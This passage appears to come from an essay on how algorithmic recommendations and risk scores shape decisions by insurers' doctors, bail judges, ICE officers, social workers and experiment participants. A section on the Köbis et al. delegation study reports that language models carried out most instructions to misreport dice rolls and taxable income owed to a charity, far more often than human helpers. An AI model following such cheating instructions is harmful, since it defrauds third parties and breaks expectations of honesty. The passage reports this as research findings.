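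More time would not necessarily have changed the result either. Dopke had denied a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna's treatment of a nerve test shows that lack of review was not the only cause. Until 2014 the company had paid every claim for this test without review. It then considered adding the test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead it to deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, though the change would "create a negative customer experience". It added the test. If Muney's description is right, no doctor weighed these claims before or after the change. Lack of review explains why the doctors' values had no influence,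 but not why Cigna began denying claims it had previously paid. The obvious explanation for that is the savings, which Cigna says go to its clients and not to its own profits.

Patients sued in July 2023. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the article was misleading and that PxDx was a cheap way to find claims the plans didn't cover. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not keep that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

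At that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the allegation about review times. In August, while still questioning witnesses, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposing a schedule that runs until March 2027 for arguing whether the suit can proceed as a class action. A ruling for the patients would establish that Cigna broke its promise to them, but the court could do so without deciding what the doctors themselves valued.

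### Four minutes for a request

Another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, left a much clearer record of her values. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that she decided whether Cigna would pay for treatments such as surgery and expensive drugs before patients received them. She received recommendations from nurses rather than software, so her case is evidence about time pressure but not about decision aids in particular.

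Cigna's spreadsheets for early 2022 listed four minutes for such a request. Day and others understood this as a maximum, while Cigna called it the average time its doctors took. The spreadsheets also scored each doctor. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the scores by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes listed for each type and dividing by the hours worked. Cigna disputed the copy of the spreadsheet and the calculation but didn't say what was wrong with them.

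In October 2020 the company told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. For a doctor who handled only four-minute requests, a 70% score would mean 84 cases in an eight-hour day. Under the table's assumptions, that doctor could properly review about half of them.

Day was willing to deny claims. She had written a policy restricting a costly immune treatment that some doctors overprescribed, which she said saved Cigna millions. But she wanted to be certain before refusing a cancer patient or a sick baby, and she would not speed up. As a result, she became depressed, took leave and retired in 2022. Her case mostly shows someone resisting the pressure. Another former medical director described giving in to it: "Sometimes you just have to accept the nurse and click and close". That is the closest anyone in the Cigna reporting comes to saying that workload overrode their judgment.

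The mistakes Day remembered catching were factual, so a hurried doctor who missed them would have made an error without departing from their own values. One nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and another had mistaken a hip injury for a neck problem. Doctors also have little reason to slow down if they rarely hear about their mistakes. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal PxDx denials.

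Cigna described Day as a disgruntled former employee and said it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that rushing would lead to approvals, because denials require a letter and sometimes a phone call. Day and the other former director thought denials were faster, because nurses supplied wording for doctors to paste in. The disagreement matters because people short of time tend to choose whichever answer takes less work, which is not necessarily the harsher one.

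Other working conditions changed along with the pace. According to Day, Cigna closed its regional offices, so she could no longer walk down the hall to ask a specialist. It moved much of the nursing work to the Philippines, and she found more errors in the files. Her manager wrote that case volume counted toward raises and bonuses, though Cigna denies that it ties pay to denials or to time per case. Any of these changes could have made decisions worse, even if the doctors still had as much time as they wanted.

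### Job centers in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centers began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person a set of questions, and a computer used the answers to score how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to start. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. The government presented the system as a tool for clerks, who could change a profile they thought was wrong. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

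AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, later gave several reasons for the low figure: clerks lacked time to go into the details, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the process was objective. Only the first is about workload. The figure is weak evidence of the clerks' values, because a clerk who agreed with every profile and a clerk who never looked at one would leave the same record. It may also undercount disagreement, since clerks recorded the answers themselves and might have got the profile they wanted by rewording a question or interpreting an answer generously.

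The rules changed at the same time as the software. The law now tied each kind of help to a profile, so even a clerk with plenty of time could not simply give someone in the third group what they needed. The government dropped the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The most serious allegation of hurried review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One described reviewing dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. Officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

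The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officer's account is accurate, the length of the day doesn't explain why each target got only 20 seconds. Fifty targets at that speed take about 17 minutes, and an eight-hour day would have allowed more than nine minutes for each. The officer may have had other duties. Officers also described commanders pressing them for more targets, so the pressure could have come from orders rather than the size of the queue.

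One officer felt like a "stamp of approval", which suggests that the officer did not really weigh the decision. It does not show what the officer would have decided after weighing it. Another officer had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. Someone with that view may defer to the machine even with time to reflect.

Officers also told Abraham that, early in the war, commanders had allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill 15 or 20 civilians. The military responded that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive harm to civilians. If the officers are right, their superiors had directly changed how much weight civilian lives received. An officer who objected would have faced the same rule even with an hour to review each target.

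### Busy people who do not defer

Social workers in children's services also work under intense time pressure. If pressure were enough to make people accept recommendations, most of these social workers would defer to their tools. Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in Britain and the United States about three decision tools and found that nine combined the tool with their own judgment, five ignored it and only one deferred to it (some fell into two groups). The one who deferred had first said that risk flags would not decide a case for her. Snow then described a case in which the practitioner knew the child and had no worries, but the tool had raised five flags. The practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects that she was motivated more by caution about children than by faith in the tool.

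These interviews are weak evidence about what people do at the end of a long day. Five of the thirteen interviewees were not using their tool and had to imagine how they would, and Snow relied on earlier research for evidence of time pressure without measuring anyone's workload. The interviews still point to a gap in the argument, because ignoring a tool can also save time. Cigna's doctors had a denial ready to sign, so signing it was quickest. But a social worker who gets a risk score on top of the case notes and the referral can save a few minutes by not reading the score.

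Some tools add to the workload. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year study of a child welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect the information the algorithms needed and then repair the disruption the algorithms caused. This work came on top of their other duties, and they had limited time and resources. In such an office, the software may take time away from weighing cases even when nobody follows its recommendations.

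Several of Snow's interviewees thought that their tool helped them resist bad habits. One admitted that it was tempting to screen out families who kept coming up, and said the tool was a reminder to stop and ask, "am I being biased here?" Another said that long experience in social work builds a high tolerance for neglect, and that tools made people more reflective. Such habits are the kinds of coping routines that Lipsky described, and they had begun to pull people away from their values without software being the cause. For these two workers, an unexpected score was a reason to spend more time on a case.

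## The view that recommendations change what a mistake costs the decision-maker

In 2021, people called for the removal of Milwaukee's district attorney after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) notes that critics complained partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. If the assessment had favored low bail, the crime would have been just as terrible, but the prosecutor could have cited the assessment to defend the decision.

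On this view, officials depart from their own values because they know they will face worse consequences for a mistake if they rejected the recommendation than if they followed it. An official therefore follows the recommendation in some cases where she would otherwise have decided differently. This can happen even when she has plenty of time for the case and a full list of what went into the score. She doesn't have to trust the software, and she may even think her own judgment is better.

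McLaughlin and Spiess give several reasons to expect such a penalty. A doctor sued for malpractice can defend the treatment by showing that it followed accepted practice, but this is more likely to be questioned if the doctor rejected a standard tool's advice. A manager who hires someone unsuitable can explain the decision more easily if the candidate also did well on the screening test. Albright quotes a school therapist asking "you're just going to let them go?" about someone whom software has rated high risk.

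The penalty falls mostly on lenient mistakes. If a judge jails a man whom the software recommended releasing, nobody will see that he would have stayed out of trouble. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued.

### An extra loss for defying the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess add this penalty to the formula for the decision threshold as an extra loss that applies only to mistakes made against the recommendation. Take the judge for whom a needless detention is a loss of 1 and a harmful release is a loss of 3, which puts her threshold for detention at 25%. Suppose the form recommends detention. If she releases the man anyway and he does harm, she suffers an extra loss of 2, perhaps through hostile news coverage or a harder reelection. She therefore acts as if a harmful release were a loss of 5, and her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%.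 If the form instead recommends release, and jailing a harmless man against that advice brings her an extra loss of 1, her threshold rises to 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

| Recommendation | Cost of a needless detention | Cost of a harmful release | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| "Detain" | 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 17% |
| "Release" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 40% |

She now follows the form's recommendation for anyone whose risk she puts between 17% and 40%. Suppose she puts a man's risk at 20% after taking account of everything the recommendation tells her about the facts. By her own values she should release him, since 20% is below her 25% threshold. But when the form recommends detention, the expected loss is 1.0 (20% of 5) for release and 0.8 for detention, so she detains him. This is pure divergence, because she has made no factual mistake.

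If nobody blames her for jailing harmless people, she faces no extra loss when the form recommends release, and her threshold stays at 25%. The penalty then makes her harsher whenever the form recommends detention and never makes her more lenient.

The judge might feel the penalty even if nobody would ever review her decision. Psychologists have long found that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this leads to the same formula if the judge treats the recommended action as her starting point. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the extra losses in the example are 3 after "detain" and 1 after "release", which gives thresholds of 14% and 40%.

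Blame adds to her loss only if she is wrong, so it has no effect when she is certain and matters most in hard cases. A fixed penalty for disagreeing, however, such as a long form to fill in for every override, applies even when she is right. McLaughlin and Spiess treat such a penalty as a variant of their model. If the penalty is worse for her than a needless detention, she will detain a man she knows to be harmless.

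### Withholding uncertain recommendations

In the main model, a larger extra loss never improves decisions and often makes them worse, because the decisions stop reflecting what the judge has learned in the courtroom. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making the distorting recommendation less often, or giving no recommendation when the software's prediction is uncertain.

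One of their examples shows why withholding can help. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, so the judge's threshold for detention is 50%. The software has the half of the evidence that is in the records, and the judge sees the other half in court. Each half has a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the defendant's risk is the average of the two scores. If the records score 52, the software's best prediction is 51%, because the courtroom score it lacks is 50 on average. That prediction is just high enough to imply that she should detain the defendant.

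If a harmful release against that advice carries an extra loss of 2, her threshold falls from 50% to 25%. The records alone contribute 26 points to the average, so she detains the defendant whatever she sees in court. By her own values she should release him whenever the courtroom evidence is below 48, so she is wrong in 48% of such cases. If the software had withheld its prediction, she would have relied on the courtroom evidence and released him whenever it was below 50. She would have been wrong only when it fell between 48 and 50, or 2% of the time.

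Withholding advice can also cause errors. When the records come to 48, the software's advice favors release and, in this example, doesn't distort her decision. Withholding it there introduces errors in 2% of cases. Withholding is still worthwhile close to the middle of the scale, but she loses more useful information as the range of withheld predictions widens.

The remedy also depends on how she interprets a blank. In the example, she takes it to mean a risk of 50%. If she suspects that it hides a higher risk, the blank itself acts as a recommendation. The software's designer also has to know roughly how much extra blame she expects, which no court record contains.

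Withholding only the recommendation won't help a judge who still sees the score, because she can read a high score as advice to detain. But an explicit recommendation adds no information to the score. In the model, if she and the designer agree about how bad each mistake is, the recommendation can only distort her decisions. In 2011 Kentucky added recommendations to scores that its judges already had, but its legislature and the judges disagreed about how bad each mistake was.

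### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A court employee in Kentucky telephoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival at jail and described the case. The employee could mention whether the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the twelve yes-or-no questions that determined the level, worth up to 24 points in all. Having another case pending added 7 points, for example, and an earlier conviction for a violent crime added 1. A total of 0 to 5 was low, 6 to 13 was moderate, and 14 or more was high. The judge heard the level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes.

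On June 8, 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. The questions and points used to score risk stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk." Although 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, judges had been granting release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only about a third. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff for recommending release at 4 points instead of 14.

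Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, saw that this history could be used to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If judges only learn from a recommendation how risky someone is, the law should not have changed their decisions, since they could already learn the risk level. If a recommendation changes the consequences judges face for a mistake, lenient bail should have become more common for people at low and moderate risk and stayed as rare as before for people at high risk.

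Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offenses for which police, under the same law, were to issue citations instead of making arrests. Relative to high-risk cases, lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, or roughly half.

A closer comparison uses people just on either side of the line. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for one person and "high" for the other, and people just above the line more often had felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage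 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Since only 16% of people with 14 points got lenient bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could have inflated the figure if some judges were using the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright compared people just on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who get the same recommendation. The gap in lenient bail between them was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. New use of the levels in the other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for people near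 the line where the recommendation changes.

Albright also looked at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no points on the risk score. Any judge can see without software that such people are low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing anyone's prediction. The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier gaps are less certain than the later ones.

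The reason for the change is harder to establish. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", so a judge may be blamed less for a harmful release if the legislature recommended it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, advice to release instead works by making it worse for the judge to jail the wrong person, a mistake that hardly anyone notices. Albright's account fits Kentucky better, because harmful releases are the mistakes that judges get blamed for.

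But Albright had no measure of blame. Judges may instead have thought that they should respect a law, or taken the recommendation as a sign of what other people consider reasonable. Albright cites New York City judges who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, but a judge might say that either to avoid blame or because she believes it.

Such effects may not last everywhere. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Judges presumably feared bad press as much in the third month as in the first, so either the policy gave them little protection from blame or something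 other than fear of blame caused the early change.

### When the software stopped recommending release

Recommendations can also make decisions harsher, as they did at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers decide whether to detain immigrants. ICE's software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 5, 2017. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two thirds, so the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

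Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers always made the final decision, as an ICE spokesperson quoted in the ABA Journal said, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. Before the change, they had rejected recommendations to release well over half the time.

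The theory predicts that lopsided record if rejecting "detain" exposes an officer to criticism and rejecting "release" does not. A fixed preference for detention can't explain why releases halved overnight, though it would leave a similar record. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the software's advice, which gave officers a more immediate reason for caution than newspaper stories did. Hausman points out that ICE officers lack the independence of judges, which may have given the recommendations extra weight.

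ICE changed the software's scores for flight risk on the same day, and Hausman could not measure how much each change contributed. Some officers may have detained people because the new scores led them to think those people were more likely to flee. The Kentucky case is therefore better evidence that a recommendation matters apart from the prediction behind it, while the ICE case shows how large the combined effect can be when a manager controls both.

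### Cover for what judges already wanted

Thousands of people in Kentucky who would have faced money bail in May 2011 could expect to be released without it in July. If the judges' values and risk estimates stayed the same, their decisions must have departed from those values either before the law took effect or afterward, but the court records aren't enough to determine which.

Suppose a judge believes that a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention. Fear of bad press makes her act as if it were six times as bad, so she detains defendants whose risk of causing harm is above 14%. Once the legislature takes the blame, her threshold rises to 25%, which matches her own values. A second judge sincerely believes that a harmful release is six times as bad, so she also starts at 14%. If deference to the legislature moves her to 25%, her record will look the same as the first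 judge's, but the recommendation will have led her away from her values.

There is some evidence that fear makes judges harsher. Albright cites work by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges make harsher decisions after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next person in court from that arrest, so worry about publicity is a plausible explanation. But a vivid crime might also make judges overestimate risk, which would be a factual error.

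Judges describe the fear in interviews. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) quotes, under pseudonyms, some of the 27 judges interviewed in four large urban courts. "Judge Jones" spoke of seeing news stories about released defendants who had hurt someone and thinking "that could have been any of us". Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. "Judge Hall" admitted using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". When a victim wanted someone locked up, Hall could say that the statute and the score required a bond instead. The score apparently gave Hall cover to do what Hall already thought was right.

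But the judges used this cover selectively. When a score was inconvenient, they habitually said "despite" the score and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan watched "Judge Garcia" interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score and order the man detained because his gun had an extended magazine. Garcia also dismissed scores she considered too high, such as one for a 62-year-old with a long record who was caught with a tenth of a gram of crack. If a judge has already decided and cites the score only when it agrees with her, the score changes only how she explains her decision.

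Esthappan concludes that judges used scores mainly to justify punitive decisions. Hall's example points the other way, but Garcia's treatment of the man with the gun fits the claim that judges face no political penalty for being harsher than a score suggests. The interviews show what judges say they do. Esthappan did not measure the scores' effect on release decisions, and a judge could not have reported a shift in her threshold that she hadn't noticed.

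### A one percent target

Some employers themselves penalize staff who disagree with a recommendation. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing-home care for older Americans on private Medicare plans. Its software predicted how long each patient would need to stay. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and later within 1%. The health news outlet STAT adds, in a summary of its investigation in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, that employees who didn't stay close to the predictions could lose their jobs.

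One of STAT's cases shows how little extra time such a target allows. The software predicted that a patient named Walter would need a stay of 16.6 days, and one percent of that is about four hours. If the target applied to the total for a hundred patients like her, the staff could allow 16.6 extra days in all, and one patient who needed twice the predicted stay would use them up. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, found that a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage. Her insurer stopped paying two days later.

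This is the fixed charge from the variant of McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A case manager who keeps a patient longer than predicted moves away from the target even if the patient plainly needed the time. The model implies that people under such a rule will follow advice they know is wrong. Some naviHealth employees described something close to that. They told STAT that the technology was taking over their medical judgment even when patients obviously still needed care. When employees argued for more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

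These employees' accounts are clearer evidence of divergence than Kentucky's bail records, because the employees said what they would have preferred. But they were whistleblowers, and their colleagues may have felt differently. UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. Healthcare Dive reports that after a lawsuit alleged UnitedHealth had used the algorithm to deny claims systematically, the company denied using it for coverage decisions.

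An employer could pressure staff to shorten patients' stays without any software, but the predictions make this easier because they give each patient a number that looks like a medical finding. A manager can then enforce that number without telling anyone to send a sick person home.

### Cheating by vague instruction

Managers and officials may also feel less responsible for harm they never explicitly ordered. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested a version of this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60.

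In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. Some told the program what to report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, one that sometimes exaggerated, and one that was all sixes. The rest turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

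About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote exact rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who turned the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how dishonest each method makes people feel when they cheat. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to see herself as a liar, while someone who turns a dial toward profit gets much the same result without spelling out the lie. The experimenters assigned people to the four methods at random, so the groups should not have differed in how much they valued honesty. Most of the people who cheated with the dial would probably have been honest if they had reported the rolls themselves.

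The 15% figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because only the most accurate of the seven settings counted as honest, and someone who chose the setting next to it counted as a partial cheat. But the differences remained when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reported rolls exceeded the real ones.

Vagueness seems to have mattered more than whether the helper was a machine. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a language model and another person. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with exact rules, and people did not ask the machine for detectably more cheating than the person. When the task was declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they did ask the machine for slightly more, intending it to declare 82.9% of their earnings on average, compared with 85.0% for a human helper.

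The helpers differed much more. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

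These participants had only cents at stake, and they were giving orders to software rather than receiving advice from it, as a judge or doctor does. The results still raise a problem for the idea that cover merely frees officials to follow their own values. Cover that removes only the fear of blame would return the Kentucky judge to her threshold of 25%. But she may also feel less responsible for the harm itself because the legislature recommended the release. If she halves the weight she gives a harmful release, from 3 to 1.5, her threshold rises to 40%, and she would release people whom, by her own values, she should detain.

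## The view that a score changes what people weigh

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European vacation with two friends, John and Shelley. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided walking mattered more than art or friendship, but walking was the only one of the three they had a number for.

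A risk score may affect a judge in the same way. Her form shows a number for risk, but she has to remember to consider liberty and hardship. She may give risk more weight than she thinks it deserves, even if she knows exactly what went into the score, has plenty of time and doesn't fear criticism.

Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that software needs data it can count, so its builders leave out whatever they can't turn into data. A database may record what a person did without recording why. They quote the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who warned in 1971 that easily quantified variables could "dwarf those that are harder to measure". They add that an algorithm can predict whether someone will reoffend but can't determine how much reoffending should count in a sentence. When lawyers and judges argue about whether the prediction is accurate, they may stop asking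 how much reoffending should count.

Solove and Matsumi also argue that machines can't make value judgments at all. That claim is harder to defend now that language models write moral advice on request. But the worry about scores could be right even if that claim is wrong, because it depends on how people react to numbers, which experiments can test.

### When only one feature has a number

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested this without any decision aid. They asked 1,000 people online to choose between two hotels, one better and more expensive than the other. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew the possible range of prices and ratings, so the pictures carried roughly the same information as the numbers.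 When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of people chose the better hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

Participants saw one of the two versions at random, so the two groups should have had the same tastes. Nearly one choice in five therefore depended on the format. At least one format must have led some people to choose a different hotel from the one they would have chosen on reflection, but the experiment can't show which format did.

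Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 experiments, including some in which people made real donations to charity. They think numbers have this effect because people find them easy to compare. The effect was weaker when the numbers were hard to process, and among people who felt less comfortable with numbers.

The format did not seem to change people's minds about what mattered. When people chose between two restaurants, they favored the cheaper one more often if cost was given as a number than if travel time was. In a separate experiment, people were asked which of the two features was more important. When cost was the number, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% when travel time was the number, a difference that could be due to chance.

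The effect could be larger for judges than for people choosing an imaginary hotel. Those people saw both features of the hotels on the page, while a bail form may not mention a defendant's children at all. But the effect could also be smaller, because judges have experience and a legal duty to consider certain factors.

### Separating the estimate from the weighing

Green and Chen aim to separate a score's effect on people's risk estimates from its effect on the weight they give to risk. They divide a decision into two stages, in which a person first estimates the risk and then weighs that estimate against everything else. Governments that adopt these tools usually assume that a score affects only the estimate.

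To test this assumption, Green and Chen had some people estimate risk and others make decisions. Asking each person for an estimate just before she decided would itself have made her think about risk, which is the effect they wanted to measure.

In May 2020, Green and Chen recruited 2,685 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They analyzed the results of the 2,140 who finished and passed checks on their understanding and attention. Of these, 1,040 judged bail cases and 1,100 judged applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, a random half saw a risk score. About a quarter of the people in each half estimated the risk in 40 cases apiece, and the others made decisions in 30. The cases came from a pool of 300 real defendants and 300 real borrowers. For each case, Green and Chen averaged the estimates of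 people who saw the score and used that average as the "perceived risk" for decisions made with the score. They did the same for people who did not see it.

The score was a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommendation attached. The instructions explained the competing considerations, including the harm of detention. Participants had no boss or press coverage to worry about, so fear of blame can't explain these results, though it plausibly explains what judges did in Kentucky.

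Green and Chen then fitted an equation to the decisions:

log-odds of a harsh decision = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

A harsh decision is detaining a defendant or refusing a loan. The equation uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of a harsh decision divided by the chance of a lenient one. Risk means perceived risk, in steps of ten percentage points. "Shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for people who did not. The full equation also allows for the fact that some participants are harsher than others, some cases look worse than their risk suggests, and people's decisions may shift as they work through the list.

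If the score affects only people's estimates, c and d should be zero, because people who perceive the same risk should make the same decisions whether or not they see a score. If c is positive and d is zero, people who see the score are harsher at every level of risk. If d is positive, their harshness increases more steeply with risk.

### The results for bail and loans

For loans, the score lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, and it lowered perceived risk for 92.3% of the applicants. A drop that large should have led people to approve many more loans, but they refused 23.1% of applications with the score and 22.1% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

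In the equation, c was 0.74 for loans, and d was indistinguishable from zero. At a perceived risk of 30%, the log-odds of refusal without the score were −4.15 + (3 × 0.60) = −2.35, or an 8.7% chance. With the score, they were −1.46, or an 18.8% chance.

In the bail task, the score lowered perceived risk only slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%, and detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. But decisions followed perceived risk more closely. Each additional ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it.

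| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

The equation also gives the risk at which people chose the harsh option half the time, a rough measure of the group's decision threshold. For loans, this threshold fell from 69% to 52%. By the threshold formula, people went from treating a default as a little under half as bad as wrongly refusing a loan to treating it as about nine-tenths as bad. For bail, the threshold barely moved, from 46% to 45%, but the score made people more lenient toward defendants they thought were low risk and harsher toward those they thought were high risk.

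Green and Chen estimated the consequences by simulating decisions about more than 4,000 other people in each setting. If the loan score had affected only estimates, refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the change in weighing included, they rose to 23.2%. For bail, the change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points.

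After making their decisions, participants divided 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan officer should value each. In the loans task, people who had not seen the score gave 41.0 points to likelihood of repayment, and people who had seen it gave 39.3. In the bail task, the two groups gave freedom 25.8 and 26.7 points, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant. People who had seen the score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that participants did not notice that the score had changed how they decided. If so, this is a clear case of divergence, because people's stated values stayed the same while they gave more weight to risk in their decisions.

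### Whether the weights really changed

That conclusion depends on perceived risk, which Green and Chen took from the average of other people's estimates. Individual estimates for the same case typically had a standard deviation of about 22 points. A score gives everyone the same starting point and may reduce that disagreement, which could produce the bail result without any change in values.

In a hypothetical version of the bail task, everyone detains defendants whose risk they put above 45%, with or without a score. If estimates for one defendant average 60% with a standard deviation of 22 points, about 75% of people detain him. If the score cuts the standard deviation to 15 points, 84% do. For a defendant whose estimates average 30%, the same change lowers the detention rate from 25% to 16%. Green and Chen found that, with the score, the detention rate rose from 70% to 79% at a perceived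 risk of 60% and fell from 28% to 22% at 30%. A fixed threshold and less disagreement would therefore produce results much like theirs.

They also consider whether the score made people more confident in their estimates. They answer that participants who saw the score did not report greater confidence, and that confidence can't explain why loan refusals rose even for applicants with almost no perceived risk. Both points somewhat weaken the confidence explanation but don't rule it out. People can agree more with others without feeling more confident, and the two tasks could have different explanations.

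Green and Chen also say that greater confidence in a risk estimate would have the same effect as greater concern about risk, since perceived risk would determine more of the decision either way. That is true of the effect on defendants, but a judge who relies more on an estimate because it has become more reliable is still acting on her own values, unlike one who has come to care more about risk than she thinks she should.

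The loans result has a different weakness. Without the score, people put the average risk of default at 38.5%, but only 15.3% of those borrowers defaulted. Few people know how often home-improvement loans fail. Someone might think an ordinary applicant is probably fine, put his risk at 40%, and approve the loan if asked to decide. After seeing a run of scores such as 10% and 20%, she might think the same of him and make the same decision, but put his risk at 20%. She would only have learned what the percentages mean, but in the equation she would appear to have become more cautious.

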